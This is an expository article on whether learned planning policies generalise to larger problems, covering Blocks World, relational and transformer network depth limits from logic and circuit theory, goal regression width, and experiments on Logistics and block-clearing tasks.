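# Can learned policies generalise to larger problems by finding shortcut rules?

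## Blocks World, relational networks and two meanings of "shortcut"

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions that achieve a goal. The traditional method is search, in which a program tries out actions in a model of the world until it finds a sequence that reaches the goal. A newer method trains a neural network to choose actions without searching. Such a network is a learned policy, a function that takes the current state and the goal and returns the next action. Researchers usually train policies on small problems, where good solutions take little computation to find, and hope for size generalisation, which means solving problems with more objects than any seen in training. Larger problems are one kind of out-of-distribution problem, which is a problem drawn from a distribution that differs from the training distribution in size or structure.

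The main obstacle to size generalisation is that a network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of sequential steps, while many planning tasks need more steps as the number of objects rises. More training data does not remove this obstacle. The network must either run for longer on larger problems or use a shortcut that makes the extra steps unnecessary.

### A tower of three blocks

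Blocks World is the classic small example in planning. It has a table, some blocks, and a hand that can hold one block at a time. A predicate is a property of an object, or a relation between objects, that is true or false in a given state. For example, on(x, y) is true when block x sits directly on block y, on-table(x) when x sits on the table, and clear(x) when nothing sits on x. A predicate with names filled in, such as on(C, B), is an atom, and a state is the set of atoms that are true.

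Each action changes a few atoms. The main example in *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) is a version of Blocks World in which the hand can take a block off another, put a block on another, pick one up from the table, or place one there. Taking C off B requires on(C, B) and clear(C) to be true and the hand to be empty. Afterwards the hand holds C, and B is clear.

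Course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) give a small example. Block A is on the table, B is on A, and C is on B. The goal is on(A, B) and on(B, C), which is the same tower in reverse order. Six actions solve it: take C off B, put C on the table, take B off A, put B on C, pick up A, and put A on B.

That list is a plan, and it solves one problem. With a fourth block on top of C, its first action becomes impossible. A policy has to cover every problem in the domain. Given a state, it returns one action, the hand carries the action out, and the policy receives the new state and chooses again. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, give a simple policy for all of Blocks World, which is to put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. On the three-block tower this takes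 eight actions where the plan took six, because it puts B on the table unnecessarily. Finding shortest plans in Blocks World is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every problem, and a compact policy that always succeeds will often take more actions than necessary.

### The same weights for any number of blocks

An ordinary feed-forward network has a fixed number of inputs, so one built for three blocks cannot accept four. A relational neural network avoids this limit by applying the same weights to every object or tuple of objects. The best-known kind is the graph neural network, which keeps a vector of numbers for each object and updates it in every layer using the vectors of related objects.

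*Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019) introduced an architecture in which the sharing is easy to see. For each ordered pair of different blocks, a Neural Logic Machine stores some numbers between 0 and 1, each of which can be read as the probability that a certain relation holds for the pair. It does the same for single blocks and, if required, for triples. The same small network computes the next layer's numbers for every pair, so the number of weights is the same for three blocks (6 ordered pairs), ten blocks (90) and fifty blocks (2,450).

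So the arithmetic in each layer of such a network grows quickly with the number of blocks. It can all be done in parallel, because no pair has to wait for another pair in the same layer. But the number of layers is fixed, and so is the number of steps in which one result can build on an earlier one.

### Layers as quantifiers

A relational network's depth is the number of layers it applies in sequence. Its breadth is the largest number of objects that it represents jointly in one feature. For example, a Neural Logic Machine that stores features for pairs of objects but not for triples has breadth 2.

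Both have counterparts in first-order logic, the logic of "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). Take the definition of a clear block:

clear(x) ← ∀y ¬on(y, x)

Block x is clear if, for every block y, y is not on x. A Neural Logic Machine evaluates "for all" by taking the minimum over all y, so a single block on x makes the answer false. For "there exists", it takes the maximum. Each quantifier requires one such pass over the objects, which takes one layer. "And", "or" and "not" add no layers, because the small network inside each layer can handle them. Breadth 2 is enough for this formula, which has two variables, x and y.

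Now suppose the question is whether exactly one block rests above x:

∃y (on(y, x) ∧ ∀x ¬on(x, y))

There has to be a block y on x, and y has to be clear, meaning that no block is on it. The inner quantifier has to be evaluated before the outer one, which makes two layers. The number of variables doesn't increase, because the inner part no longer refers to the original block x and can reuse its name. Depth therefore depends on the nesting of quantifiers, while breadth depends on the number of variables in use at once. A rule that links x to y through an intermediate block z involves three objects, and as Dong and colleagues point out for transitive relations, a network has to inspect all three jointly to apply it.

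This logic also has counting quantifiers, written ∃≥k and meaning "there are at least k". *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025) give the standard observation that these add no expressive power when variables are unlimited. For example, "at least three blocks stand on the table" can become "there are x, y and z, all different, and each stands on the table". That translation uses three variables where ∃≥3 uses one, so counting quantifiers can add expressive power when breadth limits the number of variables.

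How tight is the match between networks and formulas? For breadth, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressiveness and Generalization of Hypergraph Neural Networks*, state it in both directions. Any counting formula with B variables has a network of breadth B that computes it, given enough layers, and some formulas with B variables are beyond every network of breadth B − 1, however deep. (Conventions vary here. A graph network that stores vectors only for single objects behaves like a Neural Logic Machine of breadth 2, because each of its updates combines an object with another one.)

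Grohe (2021), in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, explains a bound based on depth that holds whatever functions the layers contain. If no two-variable counting formula with quantifiers nested d deep can tell two objects apart, a graph network with d layers gives both the same output. Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga (2025), in *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*, prove an exact correspondence for networks that stop counting identical neighbours beyond some limit k. Every such network with L layers is equivalent to a first-order formula nested L deep. Networks that add up their neighbours without a limit can also recognise, for instance, an object with twice as many neighbours of one type as of another, which no first-order formula expresses. This extra counting power does not help a network reach further along a chain in the same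 number of layers, because Grohe's bound covers unlimited sums too.

### "Above" and the steps it needs

The relation "above" is where a fixed depth starts to hurt. Block x is above block y if x sits on y, or on a block that sits on y, and so on down. No single formula built from on(x, y) with a fixed number of quantifiers covers "and so on", but a definition that refers to itself does it in two lines:

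above(x, y) ← on(x, y)

above(x, y) ← ∃z (on(x, z) ∧ above(z, y))

The organisers of IPC-4, the 2004 international planning competition, gave this definition as their example of a derived predicate, which is computed from the basic predicates and added to the description of the state. The predicate is the transitive closure of "on", meaning that it holds between two objects when a chain of "on" links connects them. Because it is recursive, or defined partly in terms of itself, a short definition covers chains of any length.

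In the three-block tower, the first line gives above(B, A) and above(C, B). One use of the second line then gives above(C, A), the only remaining fact. In a tower of fifty blocks, the top and bottom blocks are 49 links apart, so the last fact appears only in round 49. Each use of the second line contains a quantifier and so needs its own layer. The computation therefore grows with the tower, even though the definition is still two lines long.

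A broader network can cover the same distance in fewer layers. Grohe gives a three-variable formula that doubles the distance at every level of nesting: x and y are 2n steps apart if some z lies n steps from each. Six levels cover up to 64 links, enough for the tower of fifty. Luo and colleagues prove the corresponding result for networks that detect a path of length k or less. At breadth 2 the depth has to grow in proportion to k, while at breadth 3 it need only grow with the logarithm of k. The depth still grows, though, and by a theorem of logic no fixed number of layers can compute "above" from "on" for towers of every height.

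Size generalisation is puzzling because weights trained on towers of five blocks fit a tower of fifty without any change, yet the network performs the same number of sequential steps as it did for five. Mao and colleagues describe two ways out, a looped network and a shortcut. A looped network applies the same layer repeatedly, for more rounds on larger problems, which adds steps without adding weights.

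### Valid and spurious shortcuts

The word "shortcut" has two uses in machine learning, one approving and one disapproving. A valid shortcut is a computation that takes fewer sequential steps and still gives the right answer on every instance in its stated range. Mao and colleagues give the example of finding the topmost block above some block A, which is the block to move first when clearing A. Finding it by following "on" links upwards takes more steps in a taller tower. If the state already contains "above", the block is the B for which above(B, A) ∧ clear(B) is true. This takes a single lookup and is correct for any number of blocks.

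The relation "above" changes whenever a block moves, so something has to keep it up to date. If "above" is part of the input, a program outside the network has already followed the chain of blocks, and the policy's success on tall towers is no evidence that training discovered the relation. If the network computed "above" itself, it needed enough layers to follow the chain. When a policy is reported to generalise to larger problems, we can't tell which of these happened unless we know what was in the input.

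A spurious shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer on typical training problems only because of their statistics. Imagine a training set in which every problem has one tower, perhaps with a few loose blocks beside it, and A is somewhere in the tower below the top. The rule

clear(B) ∧ ¬on-table(B)

then picks out the topmost block above A every time. It is even cheaper than the valid rule, as it needs neither "above" nor any mention of A. With a second tower on the table, it has two candidates and no means of choosing between them.

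Testing the rule on taller single towers would never expose this mistake, because the rule is correct for a single tower of any height. Only problems with a different structure reveal it. Whether a shortcut is valid or spurious therefore depends on the range of problems it is meant to solve, and this one is valid if that range includes only single towers.

Luo and colleagues prove that being correct on all problems up to some size can rule out such mistakes. Suppose a relational network of some fixed shape and fixed numerical precision can compute the desired function on inputs of every size. Then there is a size N such that any network of that shape and precision that is correct on all inputs up to size N is also correct on all larger ones. This is because a fixed number of bits per feature allows only finitely many different networks, so a large enough collection of small problems contains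 a counterexample to each wrong one. Two towers of two blocks are enough to refute the rule above. Real training sets, however, are samples rather than complete collections, so which counterexamples they contain depends on the sampling procedure. The theorem also doesn't apply to computing "above" from "on", because no network of fixed depth can do so at every size.

### Three things that "larger" can mean

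A test problem can be larger than the training problems because it has more objects, because the policy has to follow a longer chain before it can choose one action, or because the plan is longer. These often increase together, so they are easy to confuse, but they place quite different demands on a network.

Adding objects to a problem does not always make the chains longer. In the Assembly3 task, Mao and colleagues asked a policy to select three objects in turn, one of each of three types, so that the first matched the second and the second matched the third. To choose the first object well, the policy must look two matches ahead, however many objects there are. A two-layer network trained on 10 objects succeeded every time with 10, 30 and 50. A one-layer network succeeded only 20% of the time with 10 objects and never with 50. Dong and colleagues also got perfect results on path-finding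 when they trained on graphs of at most 12 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 50. But they kept the distance from start to target at 4 in the tests, and training had included distances up to 5, so the larger graphs did not require longer chains.

Even in Blocks World, the number of blocks is a poor guide to the length of the chains. Both groups used a random problem generator that adds blocks one at a time, placing each on the table or on a randomly chosen clear block. If all the options are equally likely, ten blocks end up in about four towers and fifty blocks in about nine. The average tower is therefore only about twice as high with five times as many blocks.

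Long plans need not involve any chains. To put all the blocks on the table, a policy can repeatedly move down any clear block that is not there yet. More blocks make the plan longer, but each decision stays as simple as before, because the network runs again after every action and the blocks' positions show how much has been done. In Dong and colleagues' Blocks World tests, the average solution rose from 12 moves with ten blocks to 84 with fifty, but that increase alone does not show how deep the network had to be.

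Ståhlberg and colleagues trained a graph network with 30 layers on problems of 4 to 7 blocks and tested it, still with 30 layers, on problems of 9 to 17. It solved all 20 test problems with plans averaging 39.5 actions, more than the number of layers. But a tower of 17 blocks has only 16 "on" links, so no chain of these links in the test could exceed the number of layers. Ståhlberg and colleagues warn that a learned policy may fail at something as simple as clearing a block if the blocks above it far outnumber the layers.

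## Why a fixed number of layers cannot work out "above" from "on"

Suppose block A is at the bottom of a tower of five blocks, a second tower of five stands next to it, and the goal is to clear A. A good policy takes the top block off A's tower and leaves the other tower alone. But the two top blocks have the same surroundings, since each is clear and sits on a block that sits on another block. The towers differ only at the bottom, where only A is part of the goal, and a graph network with three layers cannot carry that difference to the top.

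### How far information travels in three layers

A graph network computes each block's first vector from the block's own properties, such as whether it is clear and whether the goal mentions it. Each layer then updates the vector using only the blocks directly above and below. The blocks in each tower are numbered from 1 on the table to 5 at the top, so A is block 1 of the left tower.

Before the first layer, A's vector differs from that of block 1 on the right because the goal mentions only A. Blocks 2 to 5 have the same vectors in both towers. In the first layer, block 2 on the left receives A's vector, so its own vector can become different from that of block 2 on the right. Blocks 3, 4 and 5 receive the same inputs in both towers, so their vectors still match. The second layer can carry the difference to block 3, and the third can carry it to block 4. After the third layer, block 5 still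 has the same vector in both towers, so the network gives the two top blocks the same score, whatever its weights.

In general, a graph network with L layers cannot distinguish the top blocks of two towers that each have L + 2 blocks. Some networks add a global readout, a sum over all objects that every object receives in each layer. This doesn't help, because both top blocks receive the same sum. The policy can still clear A by taking both towers apart, but with ten towers, most of its moves could be useless.

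Grohe describes an algorithm, colour refinement, that makes the argument general. The algorithm first colours each object by its labels. Then, in every round, it gives two objects different colours if their old colours differed or if they have different numbers of neighbours of some colour. If two objects still share a colour after L rounds, every graph network with L layers gives them the same vector.

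### The theorem from logic

The argument about two towers does not cover networks that represent three or four objects jointly, because these carry information further in each layer, but a theorem from logic does cover them. Two objects are one step apart if they appear together in some atom. A formula is local if its truth for given objects depends only on what lies within some fixed number of steps of them, called its radius. *Local-Order-Invariant Logic on Classes of Bounded Degree* (2025) reviews the locality theorems, which show that every first-order formula is local, with a radius that depends on the formula and not on the number of objects. *On the locality of arb-invariant first-order formulas with modulo counting quantifiers* (2016) notes that this remains true when the logic includes various kinds of counting quantifiers.

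It follows that no such formula defines "above" from "on". Take a formula with radius 2 and a single tower of 13 blocks, numbered from the table up. Let y be block 4 and x be block 10. Blocks 2 to 6 lie within two steps of y, and blocks 8 to 12 lie within two steps of x. These two runs do not touch, and neither includes the block on the table or the clear block at the top. Each is just five blocks in a row with the chosen block in the middle. If x and y swap names, their surroundings stay the same, so the formula must give above(x, y) and above(y, x) the same truth value. But only above(x, y) is true, so the formula gets one of them wrong. For a formula with radius r, a tower of 4r + 5 blocks gives the same contradiction.

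There is also a proof by counting. In the relation "on", each block has at most one block beneath it. In "above", the blocks in a tower of n have 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1 blocks beneath them, which makes n different totals. If every object has only a few partners in the input relations, a relation defined by a fixed formula can have only a limited number of different totals, even with counting quantifiers. A tall enough tower exceeds that limit, so no fixed formula can define "above" from "on" for towers of every height.

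The radius grows as quantifiers are nested more deeply, roughly doubling with each level. According to *First-Order Logic with Counting* (2017), if every kind of neighbourhood of radius 2^(q−1) − 1 occurs equally often in two whole graphs, no first-order formula with quantifiers nested q deep can distinguish them. For q = 5, the radius is 15. This rate is close to the best possible. For a graph of n objects, quantifiers nested log₂ n deep can express that a path links two objects, while log₂ n − 2 levels are too few.

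*Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (2025) proves that graph networks with a global readout can compute some things that two-variable counting logic cannot express. The two top blocks still tie in these networks, because the tie does not depend on the logic.

Distance in these arguments depends on which relations the input contains. If "above" is one of them, any two blocks in the same tower appear together in an atom, so they are one step apart. A single layer then carries the information about A to the top of a tower of any height.

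### Transformers and an unproved separation

Numbering the blocks also shortens the distances between them. If a formula can compare the numbers, any two blocks appear together in an atom of the form x < y, so the basic locality theorem no longer rules anything out. The same applies to transformers, the networks behind large language models, because a transformer reads a sequence of tokens, each with a position, and its attention mechanism lets each token draw directly on many others in every layer.

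Numbering the objects is not enough alone to define "above". *Hanf Locality and Invariant Elementary Definability* (2025) cites a 2012 result by Anderson and colleagues about formulas that may use a numbering if the answer is the same for every numbering. These formulas are still local. Their radius grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of objects, so a tall tower can exceed it. But the 2016 work on modulo counting shows that locality can fail when a formula can use a numbering and also test, for example, whether a total is odd or even. A transformer has positions and can count by averaging over tokens, so locality does not settle what it can do.

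For transformers, the known results come from circuit theory instead. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates with any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count within one layer. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives the standard result that a circuit family in TC⁰ can compute one pass through a transformer if the transformer has a fixed number of layers and the number of bits in its arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ even if the length of its vectors, or the number of blank tokens added to its input, grows polynomially.

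However, nobody has proved that "above" lies outside TC⁰. An ordinary program can decide whether x is above y by following "on" links down from x, remembering only which block it has reached. This takes memory logarithmic in the number of blocks, so the problem belongs to L, the class of problems solvable with that much memory. TC⁰ is contained in L, so a proof that "above" lies outside TC⁰ would also prove that the two classes differ, which is an open problem. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) states that the more general problem of deciding whether a directed graph has a path between two nodes lies outside TC⁰ if L differs from NL, the corresponding class for nondeterministic programs.

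This open problem is close to the theorem from logic. Uniform TC⁰ contains exactly what first-order logic with counting can define when the objects are numbered. Logicians have proved that this logic cannot define "above" without the numbering, but they have no proof for the case with numbering. Recent progress elsewhere in complexity theory has not changed this. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result does not supply a technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

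*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) derives a more precise limit from a different assumption. It compares a transformer to a group of computers that exchange messages in rounds, each with much less memory than it would need to store the whole input. Each transformer layer corresponds to a constant number of rounds. A well-known conjecture says that such computers need a number of rounds proportional to log N to distinguish one cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2. If the conjecture is true, a transformer of moderate width needs a depth that grows at least with the logarithm of the longest distance in the graph. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) derives a similar limit for a whole family of graph problems. That limit does not apply to transformers with vectors about as long as the input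 or with more than polynomially many blank tokens.

The conjecture does not apply directly to towers, because blocks never form cycles. But *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* also discusses a proof in a model that limits how much information can pass from earlier to later parts of the input. That proof uses only graphs made of separate directed paths, and a set of towers is such a graph.

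### Doubling on a tower of 17 blocks

A depth that grows with the logarithm of the input is also sufficient. The method is the doubling formula from Grohe's survey, and a tower of 17 blocks shows how it works. The tower has 16 "on" links, and 136 facts of the form above(x, y) are true of it. Both methods below begin by copying "on" into "above", which gives the 16 facts about blocks one link apart. The slower method then applies the recursive line of the definition of "above", which extends every chain by one link per round. Counting the copying as the first round, it finds the last fact, that block 17 is above block 1, in round 16. The faster method joins two chains that it has already found:

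above(x, y) ← ∃z (above(x, z) ∧ above(z, y))

| Rounds after copying "on" | One link per round: longest chain | Facts found | Doubling: longest chain | Facts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 31 | 2 | 31 |
| 2 | 3 | 45 | 4 | 58 |
| 3 | 4 | 58 | 8 | 100 |
| 4 | 5 | 70 | 16 | 136 |
| 15 | 16 | 136 | – | – |

The fourth doubling finds above(17, 1) by joining above(17, 9) and above(9, 1), which are eight links each. The third doubling had built each of those from two chains of four links. (Some networks do slightly better than doubling. For one simplified kind of transformer with L layers, the exact limit is a distance of 3^L.)

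Doubling requires the network to process three objects at once. The slower method can find only the blocks above A by marking them one at a time. It marks any block that sits on A or on a marked block, and each round compares pairs of blocks along the 16 links. Doubling needs the relation for every pair, since any block might be the midpoint of a chain, so each round has to check every combination of x, z and y. With 17 blocks, there are 17³ = 4,913 combinations, including those that repeat a block.

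Merrill and Sabharwal build a looped transformer that performs these steps, with 17 layers at the start, two that repeat, and one at the end. Its input for n objects has one token for each of the n² pairs, showing whether a link exists, and n³ blank tokens, one for each triple. The first repeated layer fills in each triple (x, z, y) by checking whether the network has already recorded chains from x to z and from z to y. The second records a chain from x to y in that pair's token if the check succeeded for at least one z. For 17 blocks, their rule sets five repetitions, one more than necessary because it rounds up the logarithm of the number of blocks, so the whole network has 28 layers.

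They also calculate that an ordinary transformer with a fixed 32 layers could handle any graph of up to 128 nodes in this way, and one with 80 layers could handle up to 2.1 billion. These figures account only for depth. The construction also needs about two million blank tokens for 128 nodes and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so the 80-layer figure has no practical meaning for this particular method.

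Transformers can avoid the triples when each object has only one link to follow. Sanford and colleagues show this with a task on strings of letters. Starting from the last letter, the network finds that letter's previous occurrence and moves to the letter just after it. This is one hop, and the task is to make k hops. In the string "baebcabebdea", one hop leads to b and two lead to c. A transformer with vectors of constant size can do this in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers. If each token stores the position eight hops away, it can look up the position stored there, which is sixteen hops from its own.

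A block also sits on at most one other block, so storing one position per block would be enough to jump down a tower in the same way. Relational networks usually have no names or positions for objects, so they cannot store such an address. A graph network can also send messages only along existing links. Sanford and colleagues cite Loukas (2019), who showed that if a graph network's vectors stay short, the depth it needs to decide whether part of a graph is connected grows at least as a power of the number of edges.

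### Updating "above" after each move

A policy need not compute "above" from scratch at every step, because one move changes very little of it. Suppose the hand moves a clear block x onto block y. Afterwards x is above y and above everything that y was above. No other block's entries change: x was clear, so nothing was above it, and no chain between two other blocks ran through it. For any blocks u and v, the new relation is

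above′(u, v) ← (u ≠ x ∧ above(u, v)) ∨ (u = x ∧ (v = y ∨ above(y, v)))

Suppose the top block of the 17-block tower moves onto a separate tower of three. It was above 16 blocks, so the update deletes those 16 entries, copies the two entries of the block it now sits on, and adds an entry for that block itself. If the moved block goes onto the table instead, the update only deletes the 16 entries.

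The formula contains no quantifiers, so a network can apply it in a constant number of layers, however tall the towers are. The long computation is still needed, but it is spread over the actions. Stacking 17 blocks that start on the table takes 16 moves, and each move adds one block's entries to the "above" relation.

Sushant Patnaik and Neil Immerman founded the study of such updates, called dynamic complexity, in the 1990s. They asked which properties a program can keep up to date with first-order formulas as its input changes, if it can store extra relations from one change to the next. One of their examples is whether a path connects two objects in a graph without directed cycles, which no first-order formula can define from the links alone. Removing a link is harder to handle in a general graph than in Blocks World, because another path may still connect the same two objects. This cannot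 happen in a tower, where each block rests on at most one other block.

This method has two requirements that an ordinary learned policy does not meet. It needs memory between actions, but an ordinary policy receives only the current state and the goal at each step. It also needs a correct initial relation. If all the blocks begin on the table, that relation is empty and needs no computation, but if they begin in towers, computing it requires following the chains once before the first move. Mistakes also spread, because a wrong entry for y is copied to x and then to every block that the hand later stacks on x.

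### What training finds

All of these results concern which functions a network can express, meaning that some setting of its weights computes them. If no setting computes "above" for all towers, training cannot find one, but even if such a setting exists, training may not find it.

Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on the hopping task, using strings of 100 letters and up to 16 hops, the number of links in a tower of 17 blocks. The four-layer network learned to make up to 4 hops, the five-layer network up to 8, and the six-layer network up to 16. Each of these limits matches their formula. The attention patterns inside the trained networks also corresponded closely to the intermediate positions that their construction computes, so training seems to have found the doubling method rather than a different method with the same accuracy.

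Merrill and Sabharwal ran a similar comparison on a harder task, in which a transformer reads a sequence of rearrangements of five items and must report their combined effect after each one. They trained on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements and measured how far into a sequence each network stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in their theoretical construction. By their fitted line, 6 layers are enough for about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers for about 310. Increasing width helped much less. In six-layer networks, making the vectors eight times as long raised the length only from about 9 rearrangements to about 30. These figures come from the best of several training runs at each size, so typical runs may do worse.

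Sanford and colleagues left open the theoretical question of how training arrives at such solutions. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) studies this question for depth-first search, where the distance a transformer can look ahead also grows exponentially with its depth.

Neither experiment tested size generalisation, because the test problems were no longer than the longest training problems. Sanford and colleagues' formula gives seven layers for 32 hops, so their six-layer network could not be expected to handle 32 even though it had learned the right method for 16.

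## Clearing a block with a deeper network or one extra predicate

Even a network that has learned the right method has too few layers when the chains get longer. Mao and colleagues tried to fix this in planning by adding layers as the number of objects grows. They also proposed adding the predicate "above" to the state to avoid the extra layers. Both ideas start from goal regression, an old search method that works backwards from the goal.

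### Working backwards from the goal

A tower has A on the table, B on A, C on B and D on C. The hand is empty and the goal is clear(A). Taking B off A would achieve this, but it requires B to be clear and the hand to be empty. B is not clear, so clear(B) becomes the goal. That requires taking C off B, so clear(C) becomes the next goal. D is clear and the hand is empty, so the search can choose taking D off C as the first action.

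Mao and colleagues write such a step as a regression rule:

clear(x) ← on(y, x), clear(y), hand-empty ‖ take y off x

Clearing x means achieving the three conditions from left to right and then taking the action after the bars. The order matters because clearing y can leave a block in the hand, so emptying the hand first would be pointless.

After the first action, the hand holds D, and the policy starts again from clear(A). The rule leads to clear(B), and C, the block on B, is now clear. But the hand is full, so the goal becomes emptying it, and the policy puts D on the table. It then takes C off B, puts C on the table, and takes B off A, which clears A.

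A simpler form of backward search keeps a set of atoms that must be true together. It picks an action that makes one of them true, removes that atom from the set, and adds the action's conditions. The number of possible sets doubles with each additional atom. Four blocks give 25 atoms (12 for "on", 4 each for "on-table", "clear" and "holding", and 1 for the empty hand), so there are about 33 million possible sets. Mao and colleagues instead use what they call serialised goal regression, which commits to an order and pursues one atom at a time, as in the example.

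### Regression width

A search that pursues one condition at a time can undo a condition it has already achieved. When the hand holds D, putting D back on C empties the hand just as quickly as putting it on the table, but then C is no longer clear. So the search must keep clear(C) as a constraint while it empties the hand. It need not protect on(C, B) while it clears C, because no shortest way of clearing C moves C.

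The regression width of a rule is the largest number of constraints that the search must carry at once while applying it, including any it was already carrying. A problem has regression width k if rules of width k are enough to solve it by a shortest plan. In addition, any shortest plan that respects the listed constraints must also leave the unlisted earlier conditions true. Clearing a block has width 1.

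With N atoms and width k, the search takes time proportional to N^(k+1), apart from further polynomial factors, because it solves each combination of a goal and up to k constraints only once. At width 1, four blocks give 25 atoms and about 25² = 625 combinations, compared with 33 million sets in the simpler search. Fifty blocks give 2,601 atoms and about 6.8 million combinations, which a computer can still handle easily.

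Regression width adapts an older idea. In *Act local, think global*, Chen and Gimenez (2007) looked for a general reason why many standard planning domains are tractable, and based their answer on how many variables have to change to bring a state closer to a goal. Lipovetzky and Geffner then showed, in *Width and serialization of classical planning problems*, that many of these domains have a small width if the goal is a single atom. Their width applies to forward search from the current state. Mao and colleagues prove that a problem with regression width k has a forward width of at most k + 1. Mao and colleagues work backwards because this lets them determine directly how large a policy network has to be.

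### From search steps to layers

The search translates fairly directly into a network. The network stores the current subgoals in its features, and each further step of the search requires more layers. The network's size depends on the search it imitates.

| Search that the network imitates | Depth grows with | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Simple backward search | Length of the shortest plan | β × the largest number of atoms in a set |
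| Serialised regression | Length of the shortest plan | β × (k + 1) |
| Regression with a rule selector | Levels of subgoals × depth of the selector | The larger of β and the selector's breadth |

Here β is the largest number of objects that any one predicate takes, which is 2 in Blocks World because "on" relates two blocks. A network that imitates the simple search needs more breadth as blocks are added, since its sets of atoms keep growing. Serialised regression needs a breadth of only 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, however many blocks there are. But the depth it needs still grows with the length of the plan, and in some domains the shortest plan is exponentially long in the number of objects.

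A rule selector is a function that takes the state, the current goal and the constraints, and returns one ordered list of conditions and one action. With it, the search doesn't have to try different actions, orders and objects for the free variables. In Blocks World, a person can write the selector in a few lines. To clear x when some y sits on it, the selector returns the rule above with that y filled in. To empty a hand that holds x, it returns the action of putting x on the table. Each choice depends on atoms the network can read directly from the state, so the selector needs only a fixed number of layers. Mao and colleagues note that a simple selector may not exist where a policy has to choose objects very carefully, for example when resources are scarce.

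With a selector, the network tracks only one goal and its constraints. It repeatedly replaces the goal with its first false condition, and when all the conditions are true, it outputs the action. On the four-block tower, the goals are clear(A), clear(B) and clear(C), after which the network outputs the action. With m blocks above A, the chain has m goals, so the selector makes the network narrower, but its depth still grows with m.

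Other problems gain more when every rule has several conditions that each take further steps to achieve. The subgoals then form a branching tree, and Mao and colleagues estimate that its depth is about the logarithm of the plan's length. With two such conditions per rule, ten levels are enough for a plan of about 1,000 actions. The rule for clearing a block has only one condition that leads to a long series of further goals, so its tree is a single chain whose depth grows in proportion to the plan's length.

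All these results are upper bounds. They prove that a network of a certain size is enough, but not whether a smaller one would also work. The argument about two towers settles that question for clearing a block by a shortest plan at breadth 2.

### Six domains, and why Sokoban falls outside

Mao and colleagues apply the analysis to six standard planning domains, with a single atom as the goal.

| Domain | Regression width | Breadth | Depth | What determines the depth |
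|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 1 | Constant | Grows | Number of blocks above the target |
| Logistics (delivering packages) | 0 | Constant | Grows | Length of the route |
| Gripper (a robot carrying balls) | 0 | Constant | Constant | The robot can go directly from any room to any other |
| Rover (planetary exploration) | 0 | Constant | Grows | Length of the route |
| Elevator | 0 | Constant | Grows | Number of floors |
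| Sokoban | None | Grows | Grows | Order in which to move the boxes |

Gripper is the only one of the six that a fixed network can solve by this method at every size, because it doesn't require finding a route.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them. Regression fails in Sokoban even when the goal concerns a single box. If several boxes block the way to a square, no simple rule gives the order in which to move them, and pushing one aside may trap another. The search therefore cannot achieve one condition, protect it and move on to the next, so the domain has no regression width. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. Mao and colleagues consider it unlikely that a policy of fixed size can solve it in general.

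An extra predicate helps with only part of the difficulty. Some versions of Sokoban include a derived predicate for the squares the keeper can walk to. This removes the walking from the plan, much as "above" removes the steps along a tower, but the order of the pushes is still just as hard to find.

Problems with several goals are also harder than they appear in the table. The goals usually cannot be achieved one after another if the plan has to be as short as possible, although a policy can take them one at a time in Logistics, Gripper, Rover and Elevator if any plan will do. Mao and colleagues suggest repairing other cases with a "super predicate" that is true when two conditions both hold. Every action that affects one of the conditions then has to be split according to whether the other is true, and the number of additional actions grows exponentially with the number of conditions that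 the predicate combines.

### Tests with up to fifty objects

Mao and colleagues trained Neural Logic Machines of breadth 2 by reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by acting and receiving rewards. The results on their Assembly3 task, which needs a fixed depth of two, matched the theory's prediction. The other two tasks need a growing depth. For these, the training problems had fewer than 10 objects, and the test problems had 10, 30 and 50.

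One task was a small version of Logistics with cities and trucks but no aeroplanes, in which the policy had to find a route to a target city. The other was to clear a given block in Blocks World. On each task, a network that always had three layers was compared with one that repeated a layer more times as the number of objects n grew. The second network had n/5 + 1 layers in Logistics and n/10 + 3 in Blocks World. All figures are averages over three training runs.

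| Task and measure | Layers at 10, 30 and 50 objects | 10 objects | 30 objects | 50 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics, success rate | 3, 3, 3 | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| Logistics, success rate | 3, 7, 11 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clearing a block, average moves | 3, 3, 3 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| Clearing a block, average moves | 4, 6, 8 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

The Logistics comparison isolates the effect of depth unusually well. At ten cities the formula gives three layers, so both networks run the same number of rounds and always succeed. On larger maps the deeper network runs more rounds and succeeds far more often. The 23% of problems that the shallow network still solves at 50 cities probably includes targets close to the start and lucky guesses at junctions.

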